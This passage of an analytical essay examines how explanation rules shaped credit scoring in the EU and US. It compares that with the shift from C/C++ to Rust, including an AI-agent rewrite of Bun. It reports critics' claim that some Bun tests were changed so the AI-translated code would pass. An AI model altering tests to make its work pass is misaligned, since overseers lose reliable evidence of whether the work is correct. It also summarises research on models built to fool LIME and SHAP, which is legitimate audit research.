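In reply, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argued that the binding articles required only a general account of how a system works, which a firm can give in advance, and not the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in a binding article, but the final text left it in a non-binding recital.

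Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), argued that this distinction mattered less than it seemed, because if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full account of how it works also explains each decision. They also argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. For example, someone who knows only that a bank uses statistics and payment records has little basis for contesting its decision.

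### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first had to decide whose decision the law covered. The question arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

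The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading could also have left applicants without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it had not formally made the decision, and the bank could not have, because banks generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores.

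Credit agencies therefore need an Article 22 exception to calculate such scores, and they must give people information about the logic involved. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the judgment did not settle how much information they must give.

In February 2025, the CJEU largely settled the academic dispute in favour of a right to explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached, good enough to let them understand and challenge it. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and handing over a complicated formula would not be enough.

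A firm also cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, in private if necessary (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). German credit agencies previously had stronger protection. Blasek (2025) describes a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula, its weights and its comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the consumer's interest in transparency.

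The 2025 judgment still gives firms little reason to abandon opaque models. The Court suggested that a firm might explain a decision by saying how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by rerunning the model with different inputs. If it rejects an application with a monthly income of €2,000 but accepts the same application at €2,300, it can report that difference without knowing how the model works internally. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*.

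### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes credit scoring, except for fraud detection, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Article 13 requires the company that develops a system (the provider) to supply instructions and to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it properly. This comes closer than anything in the GDPR to regulating a model's design, but it does not require anyone to be able to follow the model's internal computation.

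Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of fully automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most for decisions that involve a human.

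Firms were due to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement bodies not being ready.

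Article 86 takes effect before the rules it depends on. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment delays only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in the amended *Article 113*. But Chapter III contains both the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk and the provider's duty under Article 13. Someone who asked for an explanation today might be told that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a deployer that wanted to help might not have the information from its provider.

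The Act may also discourage some firms from changing models. It generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period. A lender could stay exempt by leaving its opaque model unchanged, but might lose the exemption by switching to a more interpretable one in 2028.

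### SCHUFA's simpler score

A firm can respond to explanation rules by using a simpler model, explaining a complex one afterwards, adding a human reviewer or withdrawing the product. The most prominent example of a firm using a simpler model in response is SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany.

Its new score adds up points for 12 criteria:

$$S = p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_{12}(x_{12})$$

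Here $x_j$ is what SCHUFA knows about the person on criterion $j$, and $p_j$ is a published rule that turns it into points. The criteria include the age of the person's oldest credit card, the number of recent credit enquiries and any missed payments. Huertas gives the points for missed payments in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Someone with none gets 264 points, out of a maximum total of 999. Someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. Someone with a recently settled debt therefore scores 164 points lower than an otherwise identical person with no missed payments, and either can check the sum by hand.

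SCHUFA also stopped counting each enquiry separately when people compare offers within 28 days. It says 83% of people stay in the same score class as before, 9% move up and 8% move down. If those percentages apply to everyone in its files, more than 5 million people moved down.

The old score was opaque mainly because SCHUFA kept it secret. German law already required agencies to use a scientifically recognised statistical method. Blasek gives logistic regression as an example, and SCHUFA has long said it mainly uses this method. Logistic regression also adds up weighted factors, then converts the total into a probability. The reform is therefore more like publishing a shortened version of COMPAS, the secret American arrest-risk score, than replacing a neural network.

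Most lenders have not yet switched to SCHUFA's new score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* puts uptake at about 25% of the companies that used its old industry scores, including 8 of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects uptake to reach about 50% by the end of 2026, including 25 of the 100 largest. Companies can keep using the old scores until the end of 2028, partly because banks must notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching. For now, a bank can refuse someone on the basis of a different score from the interpretable one that person can look up.

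The new score has also drawn complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints from March to May 2026. One man with over €300,000 in cash and no debts had 695 points. Others could not find out why their rating had dropped overnight, or got only general replies when they asked. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are, but they do show the limits of an interpretable model. One person asked what their home had to do with their finances. The points table shows how many points people lose for a recent move, but not why people who have moved recently are a greater risk. It also can't explain a drop from the old score, because the old formula is still secret.

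### Did the rulings cause the change?

Huertas, a lawyer at PwC Legal, links the reform to the two rulings and says they made SCHUFA's earlier approach untenable. SCHUFA calls its reforms voluntary and gives other reasons for them. Its previous scores dated from 2016, and small loans and comparison websites had become more common since then. It also says that people want transparency and control over their data.

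The Dun & Bradstreet ruling almost certainly came too late to prompt SCHUFA to develop its new score, which companies could test from April 2025, two months after the ruling. The SCHUFA ruling is a more plausible cause because it came 16 months before the tests, and SCHUFA had known about the case since 2021. But campaigners had been demanding an open score since at least 2018, and SCHUFA would probably have updated a ten-year-old score anyway. The legal pressure seems most likely to have affected how much SCHUFA published and how few criteria it used.

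German lawmakers have since passed a more specific law on scoring. The government's reply in Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) describes the law, which passed in April and applies from November 2026. The law sets out the kinds of data that agencies may use and what they must tell people. Any further changes to the score will be even harder to attribute to the GDPR alone.

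### Explaining a complex model afterwards

Adding an explanation tool is usually cheaper than replacing a model, and it seems to be common. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms, found that three-quarters used AI and that about four in five of those used some method to explain their models. The survey covered uses from fraud detection to customer service, and the regulators did not ask what firms would have done without data protection law. Still, the results suggest that firms often meet demands for explanation without giving up complex models.

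One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features. It considers the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction when it is added. For two features, the share of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,2) - f(2)\big]$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the prediction with neither feature and $f(1,2)$ is the prediction with both. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of default unless an applicant has both a short credit history and several recent enquiries, in which case it predicts 15%. The formula gives each feature 5 of the extra 10 percentage points. That is a fair division, but an applicant might conclude that waiting for the enquiries to expire would lower the risk by only 5 points. It would in fact lower it by 10.

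An explanation can also be false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. They built a model that discriminated when an input looked real and used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. On German credit data, a model that discriminated by gender could appear to rely on the harmless feature instead. An honest lender would not build such a model, but a regulator that sees only the explanation might not detect one.

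Tests of ordinary models have been more encouraging. In 2022 the American research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested commercial explanation tools on lending models. Some tools were good at identifying the features behind a refusal, but quality varied, so a lender has to check any tool it uses against its own model.

Regulators have mostly punished firms for failing to explain automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its algorithm rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. Hamburg's authority fined another financial firm €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures. Better explanations of the same models could have prevented both fines.

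A bank that used a large language model to refuse loans would face the same duties. But people mostly use general-purpose models for work such as writing code or drafting letters, which involves no significant automated decision about an individual. Explanation rules therefore affect the bank directly and the model's developer only indirectly.

### Adding a person, or withdrawing the product

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities have said that a token approval is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling makes Article 22 harder to avoid, because a score can count as a decision even if someone else formally makes the choice.

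In the British survey, only 2% of AI uses made decisions with full autonomy. Firms may keep people involved to stay outside the rule, but they also do so because their models make mistakes. Human review may not help the applicant much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them.

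In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many public bodies to flag possible welfare fraud. The court ruled this way partly because the state would not reveal enough about how SyRI worked. The case shows that secrecy can end a system, but it does not measure the effect of the GDPR because the court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Comparable evidence from credit or insurance is hard to find because a lender that drops a planned product leaves no record for researchers to count.

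Insurers have adopted more AI while the GDPR has been in force. For a 2019 report on motor and health insurance, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, found that 31% of the 222 insurers and intermediaries it surveyed already used AI. In its 2024 report on digitalisation, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers did. The surveys covered different firms and markets, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate. The figures also include claims handling and fraud detection, where an insurer may use a complex model even if it still sets prices with a simple one. Still, they make it unlikely that the GDPR stopped insurers from adopting complex models altogether.

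### How much accuracy do simple credit models lose?

Switching to an interpretable model sacrifices less performance in credit scoring than in language modelling because credit data usually come as tables of meaningful variables, and Rudin expects interpretable models to do well on such data. In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition using about 10,000 applications for home-equity loans. Rudin's team built an interpretable model that predicted about as well as the neural networks and other complex models they compared it with.

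In other comparisons, complex models have been more accurate than simple ones. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets. Several complex methods predicted default better than logistic regression, including random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. In *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (2022), Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues added simple rules from very small decision trees to a logistic regression. One such rule might check whether income is low and debt is high. The resulting model had most of the random forest's advantage in accuracy, and people could still read it.

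Even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a bank. Alonso and Carbó (2021), at the Bank of Spain, compared models on loans from a large Spanish bank. They estimated that replacing a form of logistic regression with boosted trees, another complex method, could reduce the capital the bank had to hold by 12.4% to 17%. A bank that expects savings on this scale has a reason to buy an explanation tool and keep the complex model.

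It is unclear whether SCHUFA's new score is less accurate than the old one. SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that customers' tests confirm this. But Huertas advises lenders to check whether they need extra data or models of their own now that the score uses 12 criteria. If many lenders added opaque models, the published score would explain less of their decisions.

### Fifty years of American refusal letters

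The United States has had explanation rules for longer. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give people the specific reasons for refusing them credit, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and to base them on what they actually considered. It does not allow lenders to say only that the applicant didn't reach the required score.

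The official commentary describes a way to find the reasons with a scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. In this made-up example, the pass mark is 350:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 100 | 180 | 80 |
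| Age of oldest account | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| Recent enquiries | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Total | 250 | 360 | 110 |

The lender would give payment history as the main reason. But raising it to the average would bring the total to only 330, and the lender would still refuse. An American statement of reasons can therefore be accurate but leave out what would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the European court suggested giving applicants.

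Scorecards are still common in American lending, and FICO builds its scores from them. Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, 16 years before Congress passed the act. The law fits scorecards well because regulators wrote their method for finding reasons with existing scorecards in mind. The rule may have helped keep scorecards in use, since any new kind of model had to produce reasons in a format designed for them.

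The US rule requiring lenders to give reasons for denying credit has not prevented them from using more complex models. In 2018 the credit agency Equifax introduced a neural network for credit scoring, restricted so that improving a factor can never lower the score. The restriction makes reasons easier to derive, and Equifax added it to meet the rule, which suggests that such rules can affect a model's design. Upstart, an online lending company, says its machine-learning models use more than a thousand variables. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforced the rule for many lenders, warned that a model's complexity was no excuse for vague reasons and that lenders using after-the-fact explanations had to be able to check that they were accurate.

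### What would lenders have done without the rules?

Many European lenders would probably have kept simple models for consumer credit without the GDPR. A bank that uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs must get supervisors' approval, and supervisors expect the bank to understand those models. Scorecards are also cheap to run, and staff already know how to maintain them. The number of lenders that still use scorecards is therefore weak evidence about the effect of explanation rules.

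A better test would compare decisions that the GDPR covers with similar ones that it does not. It protects individuals, so a refusal of a personal loan is covered and a refusal of a loan to a large company generally is not. If $P$ is the share of personal-loan models that are simple, and $B$ is the same share for business loans, a first estimate of the rules' effect would be

$$(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

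Suppose both shares started at 90%, and $P$ fell to 80% while $B$ fell to 60%. The estimate would be $-10 - (-30) = 20$ percentage points. This would mean that complex models spread in both markets, but the rules kept many personal-loan models simple. The comparison would still have to account for other differences between the markets, such as new consumer credit laws and the different data available on companies.

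Researchers would need lenders' model records from before 2018 to do this, and lenders rarely publish them. Britain may offer another chance, because its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than the EU does, while keeping rights to information and human review. If British lenders now move to complex models faster than similar lenders in the EU, the limits on automated decisions probably kept some of them from doing so earlier. Because Britain kept the right to information, the comparison would reveal little about the effect of having to explain decisions.

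## What does the move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages show?

Over the past decade, large software companies have moved much of their new code from C and C++ to safer languages, mostly without being legally required to. They could switch gradually, they lost little or no speed, and they could count the security flaws they avoided. Pairing a language model with a proof checker has most of the same advantages, but sparse models have almost none. The success of memory-safe languages is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would adopt sparse models with a little encouragement.

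### A memory bug, and how Rust prevents it

C and C++ give programmers direct control over the computer's memory. This makes programs fast, but it also lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. These four lines of C++ contain such a bug:

```cpp
std::vector<int> scores = {70, 85};
int& first = scores[0];
scores.push_back(90);
std::cout << first;
```

The second line records where the first score is stored. The list typically has room for only two numbers, so the third line moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. The fourth line then reads from the old block, which programmers call a use-after-free. Often the program prints nonsense or crashes. But an attacker who fills the freed block before that read can make the program treat the attacker's data as its own, and may be able to take control of the program.

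Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had a bug of this kind. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Bun's networking code stored the location of a table entry while it ran a function written by the user. If that function made another request, the table could move, and the stored location would then point to freed memory.

Here is the same short program in Rust:

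```rust
let mut scores = vec![70, 85];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(90);
println!("{first}");
```

Rust's compiler, which turns the source code into a program the machine can run, rejects this because of the third line. It enforces these rules:

- Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of use.
- No reference to a value may outlive the value.
- A value may have any number of references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but never both at once.

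The third line may not change the list because the fourth line still uses `first`, which reads from the list. The programmer has to print the score earlier or copy it. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs, so the checks don't slow it down. Rust does check that list positions exist while the program runs, but this usually takes little time. Java and Python are memory-safe too, but they look for unused memory while the program runs, which makes them a poor fit for the lowest levels of an operating system.

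Some code cannot follow the rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library. Programmers put this code in a block marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for it themselves.

Rust's compiler is in effect a verifier with a built-in specification. As long as the unsafe blocks are correct, any program it accepts is free of memory errors, without anyone writing a separate proof. This takes far less work than proving a whole program correct, as the seL4 team did, but it guarantees much less, since a Rust program can still send someone's password to the wrong person.

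### The 70% finding

In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety problems. A year later, Google's Chrome team found about the same share among its serious security bugs. Google (2024) calls 70% the industry norm.

Both companies had skilled programmers who had spent years trying to prevent these bugs. Google describes how the industry first patched flaws as people found them, then added defences that made flaws harder to exploit, and later searched for flaws automatically with methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs. Each method helped but brought continuing costs, and people kept finding flaws in extensively fuzzed code. Bun's developers ran a fuzzer around the clock and checked for memory errors after every change, yet they still had a long list of memory bugs to fix.

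According to Google, memory flaws also tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities and easier to exploit remotely. Companies therefore knew how many of their flaws a safer language could prevent, and that these flaws were among the worst.

### What happened on Android

Google's Android team began prioritising memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. It left most of the old C and C++ in place, apart from bug fixes, and built tools that let old and new code work together.

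Memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The memory share of flaws can fall just because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory flaws for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, a drop of 84%. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114 a year. If other flaws had stayed at 70, the memory share in 2024 would have been 34% instead of 24%, still less than half the 2019 share.

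Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is very little data, but the upper end of a standard 95% interval is about 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. A more serious problem is that people have searched the old code for many years, while much of the Rust is new. But even if Google had found only a tenth of the Rust flaws, the density would still be 500 times lower than in C and C++.

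The one flaw, in unsafe code in an image-decoding library, let the program write past the end of a block of memory. Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator puts an unusable guard area after large blocks, so the flaw would have caused a crash instead of letting an attacker in. Google therefore intends to keep its older defences.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks, which some critics worry cancel out Rust's benefits. At the C and C++ rate, those lines would contain 200 memory flaws, but Google has found far fewer. Vander Stoep says Google does not know for certain why, but points out that most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks and that reviewers examine those blocks especially closely.

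Google expected the security gains but not the faster development. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Google also undoes medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same engineers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But C++ changes may more often involve old, complicated parts of the system, which could explain some of the difference. Rust's advantage in review time also grew sharply between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep attributes this to the engineers' growing experience with Rust, so a company new to the language might not see the same advantage.

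Even Android is still partway through its move to memory-safe languages. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's own Android developers added only slightly more Rust than C++.

### Why flaws disappear faster than old code

It may seem odd that memory flaws fell so quickly when most of the old code was still there. The explanation is that people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so it becomes safer with age as long as nobody adds new ones. If $V$ is the number of flaws in the code, $b$ is the number that programmers add each year and $\lambda$ is how long a flaw lasts on average, then

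$$\frac{dV}{dt} = b - \frac{V}{\lambda}$$

Google uses an average lifetime of 2.5 years. If programmers add 400 flaws a year, the total settles at $400 \times 2.5 = 1{,}000$, where fixes exactly balance new flaws. If they then write all new code in a safe language, $b$ falls to about zero and

$$V(t) = 1{,}000\, e^{-t/2.5}$$

After five years, 135 flaws remain, 7.4 times fewer than at the start, although nobody has deleted any of the old code. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software in which flaws lasted longer. By that study's figures, five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws than new code, which would leave 294.

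The equation also shows why rewriting the oldest code first is usually a poor use of time, since that code has the fewest flaws left per line. A company that rewrote it but kept writing new features in C++ would add flaws almost as fast as before. Google simulated a more realistic case, in which the code base doubles every six years and the move to safe languages takes ten years. In the simulation, the number of memory flaws fell even though the amount of unsafe code grew.

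The main weakness is that the average lifetime includes only flaws that someone has found. Old code may therefore be more dangerous than the formula suggests, and attackers with better search tools would be the first to benefit from the undiscovered flaws.

### Did governments cause the switch?

Leading firms began moving to memory-safe languages before the US government recommended them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) first recommended these languages in November 2022. By then, Android had been making the change for three years, and the share of its vulnerabilities caused by memory flaws had fallen by more than half. In December 2023 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners urged software manufacturers to publish roadmaps for removing memory flaws. In February 2024 a White House report, *Back to the Building Blocks*, argued for memory-safe languages and recommended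 mathematical proofs of correctness for important software.

The most demanding advice came that October. CISA and FBI guidance described it as dangerous for existing products that serve critical infrastructure to lack a published roadmap by 1 January 2026. Today's General Counsel's *New US Software Security Standards Target Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) called this the government's strongest push so far for memory-safe development. After receiving 78 public comments, the agencies issued a revised version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025). It recommends that manufacturers:

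- write new product lines in memory-safe languages;
- publish roadmaps for existing products by the end of 2025, unless support for the product will end before 2030;
- start with the riskiest code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption.

The agencies suggest, for example, writing new components in a memory-safe language and gradually rewriting the riskiest old ones. Android had been writing new components in such languages for about five years.

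CISA (2025) called the guidance voluntary when it announced the update, and the document states that it does not require manufacturers to avoid the practices it lists. Manufacturers therefore faced no penalty under the guidance when the date passed. They also did not have to report to the agencies, so it is hard to know how many published a roadmap. The guidance may still have had some influence through the threat of future law. Livesay (2025) reports that stakeholders saw it as a possible first step towards making manufacturers liable for insecure software.

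Government advice came too late to have caused Android's move to memory-safe languages. It probably mattered more to firms without Google's data or staff, and to engineers who needed an argument to put to their managers.

### Resistance in Linux and C++

The people who maintain old code may gain little from a switch. Linux, the operating-system kernel that Android uses, is written mostly in C, and its developers accepted Rust as an experiment in 2022. A driver written in Rust needs wrappers around the kernel's C functions. When one of those functions changes, someone has to update its wrapper, and some long-standing maintainers did not want to do that work.

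Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the leaders of the effort to bring Rust into the Linux kernel, resigned in 2024, complaining of "nontechnical nonsense". In early 2025, Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the kernel's code for giving devices direct access to memory, tried to block a Rust wrapper for it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that maintainers were free to ignore Rust but could not decide who used their code.

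In December 2025 the Linux kernel's senior developers agreed that Rust was no longer experimental. That month they also recorded the first official vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code, a timing bug involving an unsafe block. Google has had a Rust driver in production in its version of the kernel since 2025. Resistance to Rust slowed its developers and led at least one experienced colleague to leave, but the others continued the work.

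Many C++ programmers would prefer to make their own language safer. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, supports safety profiles, sets of rules that a programmer can turn on and the compiler will enforce. One profile might forbid code that could read past the end of a list. With profiles, companies could keep their existing code and staff.

Profiles have most trouble with bugs like the use-after-free above. Ordinary C++ code does not specify how long a reference has to remain valid, so a profile has to miss some bugs, reject some correct code or require extra information from programmers. A rival proposal, Safe C++, would have added checks much like Rust's, but the committee that sets the C++ standard preferred to work on profiles, then left them out of C++26, the latest version. C++26 does include a hardened standard library, which checks list positions while the program runs and so provides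 part of the benefit of a safer language without a switch. Google had already introduced similar checks in its own C++ code and reported in 2024 that they slowed its services by an average of 0.3%.

### Translating old code with AI

Leaving old code in place works for Google because it has people to keep fixing it. Other organisations depend on C programs that hardly anyone still understands. In 2024 DARPA started TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, to automate the conversion with language models and other tools. A word-for-word translation is fairly easy but achieves little, because it puts most of the program in unsafe blocks and keeps the bugs. DARPA wants Rust like a skilled programmer would write. Producing it requires working out which part of the program owns each piece of memory, information that C code does not include.

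Bun is the best-known test of whether AI can do this on a large program, although its original language was Zig instead of C. Zig has some safety checks, but programmers still have to free memory themselves. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result. He describes roughly these steps:

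1. He spent about three hours with the model writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. AI agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated the 1,448 files, and two other agents reviewed each translation for mistakes. At this point nothing worked.
3. The agents went through about 16,000 compiler errors, using them as a list of things to fix.
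4. They then fixed failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms.

The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Ordinary rewrites often take much longer than planned, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that then have to go into the new one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into 18 months or more. An 11-day rewrite mostly avoids this problem.

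The port to Rust depended on existing tests. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it works whatever language Bun itself uses. Critics said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them.

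Rust's compiler could not catch every bug either. In one place, the translated code scheduled a connection to close later through a C library but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the bug. Later, *2026 W20* (2026), a weekly summary of changes to Bun, reported that new tests had exposed a serious memory-handling mistake in one of the Rust code's basic data structures.

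By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build of a program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the build that users get. One such line contained a necessary step, so the build that users got skipped it.

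In return, the new version fixed 128 bugs and was 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. A memory leak had caused the old version to use 6.7 GB after 2,000 repetitions of a task, while the new version levelled off at 0.6 GB. Not all of the improvements are due to Rust. The program file shrank by about 20%, but a version that stayed in Zig shrank by 18%, according to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, though that version also dropped many of Bun's features.

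People outside Anthropic have had mixed reactions. The cloud company Prisma found that Bun's Rust version behaved better in production than the last stable release, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. Willison confirmed in July that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code. The web developer Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained of repeated delays and more than 5,000 open requests to change the code. He also thought the port had too many unsafe blocks to deliver the promised safety. Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, blamed Bun's earlier problems more on how Sumner worked than on the language.

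Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Bun's Rust code, the same share as in Android. But Android's engineers wrote and reviewed theirs carefully over several years, so Google's very low flaw rate may not apply to blocks that an AI translated in days.

Bun's first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release fixed over 2,900 issues, but that total covers all the team's work since version 1.3. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixes in October. These totals include bugs of every kind and do not show how many the port caused, so they cannot establish whether Bun now has fewer memory flaws. A count of memory flaws over several years, like Android's, could establish that.

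### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The table compares Rust with the main AI designs on the three things that made the language easy to adopt.

| Design | Can developers switch gradually? | Is it cheap to run? | Can they count the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Yes, one component at a time | Yes | Yes, in vulnerabilities |
| Weight-sparse model | No | No | Only in the size of circuits |
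| Activation-sparse model | No | Fairly, but expensive to train | Only in how readable its features are |
| Concept-based model | Partly | Probably | Only in how well the labels fit |
| Dense model with a proof checker | Yes, one task at a time | Yes, apart from repeated attempts | Yes, in bugs found |
| World model and verifier | Yes, one setting at a time | Depends on how cautious the model is | Only where accidents are common |

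Android's engineers could put a Rust component next to an old C++ one because the rest of the system depends only on a component's inputs and outputs, not on how it works inside. A neural network has few parts that are separated in this way. Training adjusts all the weights together, so a developer cannot give a model its next skill in sparse form and leave its other skills dense. A concept module does have a clear place, just before the output. But Steerling-8B learned its concepts and its language together, so it doesn't show that a developer could add the module to a finished model.

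The agents that ported Bun started from readable source code and used the compiler and tests to find their mistakes. They couldn't translate a dense model into a sparse one in the same way, because a dense model's weights are not readable and no test suite defines what the model should do in every situation. AI agents could help a developer rewrite the software that runs a sparse model, but the developer would still have to train the model.

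Proof checkers are much closer to Rust, because a company can verify its encryption code and leave everything else alone. The HACMS researchers, for example, proved only selected properties of their quadcopter's software. World models also allow gradual adoption, because an electricity company can build one for its grid before anyone models a hospital. But each model has to cover everything that matters to safety in its setting from the start.

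Another difference is that old code gets safer as people fix it, while each new dense model is a new set of unlabelled weights. In Android's terms, every new model consists entirely of new unsafe code. AI developers therefore cannot expect the problem to fade with time, but they also have less old material to convert. If someone found a readable design that worked as well as a dense one, a developer could use it for the whole of its next model.

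The biggest difference between sparse models and Rust is how far switching would set a developer back. In the game between two developers described earlier, a firm switches on its own only if the accidents it avoids would harm it more than falling behind. A company that adopts Rust has to train its staff and build some tools, but it hardly falls behind, and Google's figures suggest that it may eventually work faster, so even a modest security benefit is enough to justify switching. A developer that needed 8 times the compute for sparse models would fall behind by about nine months, so it would switch only if it expected to avoid very large losses from accidents.

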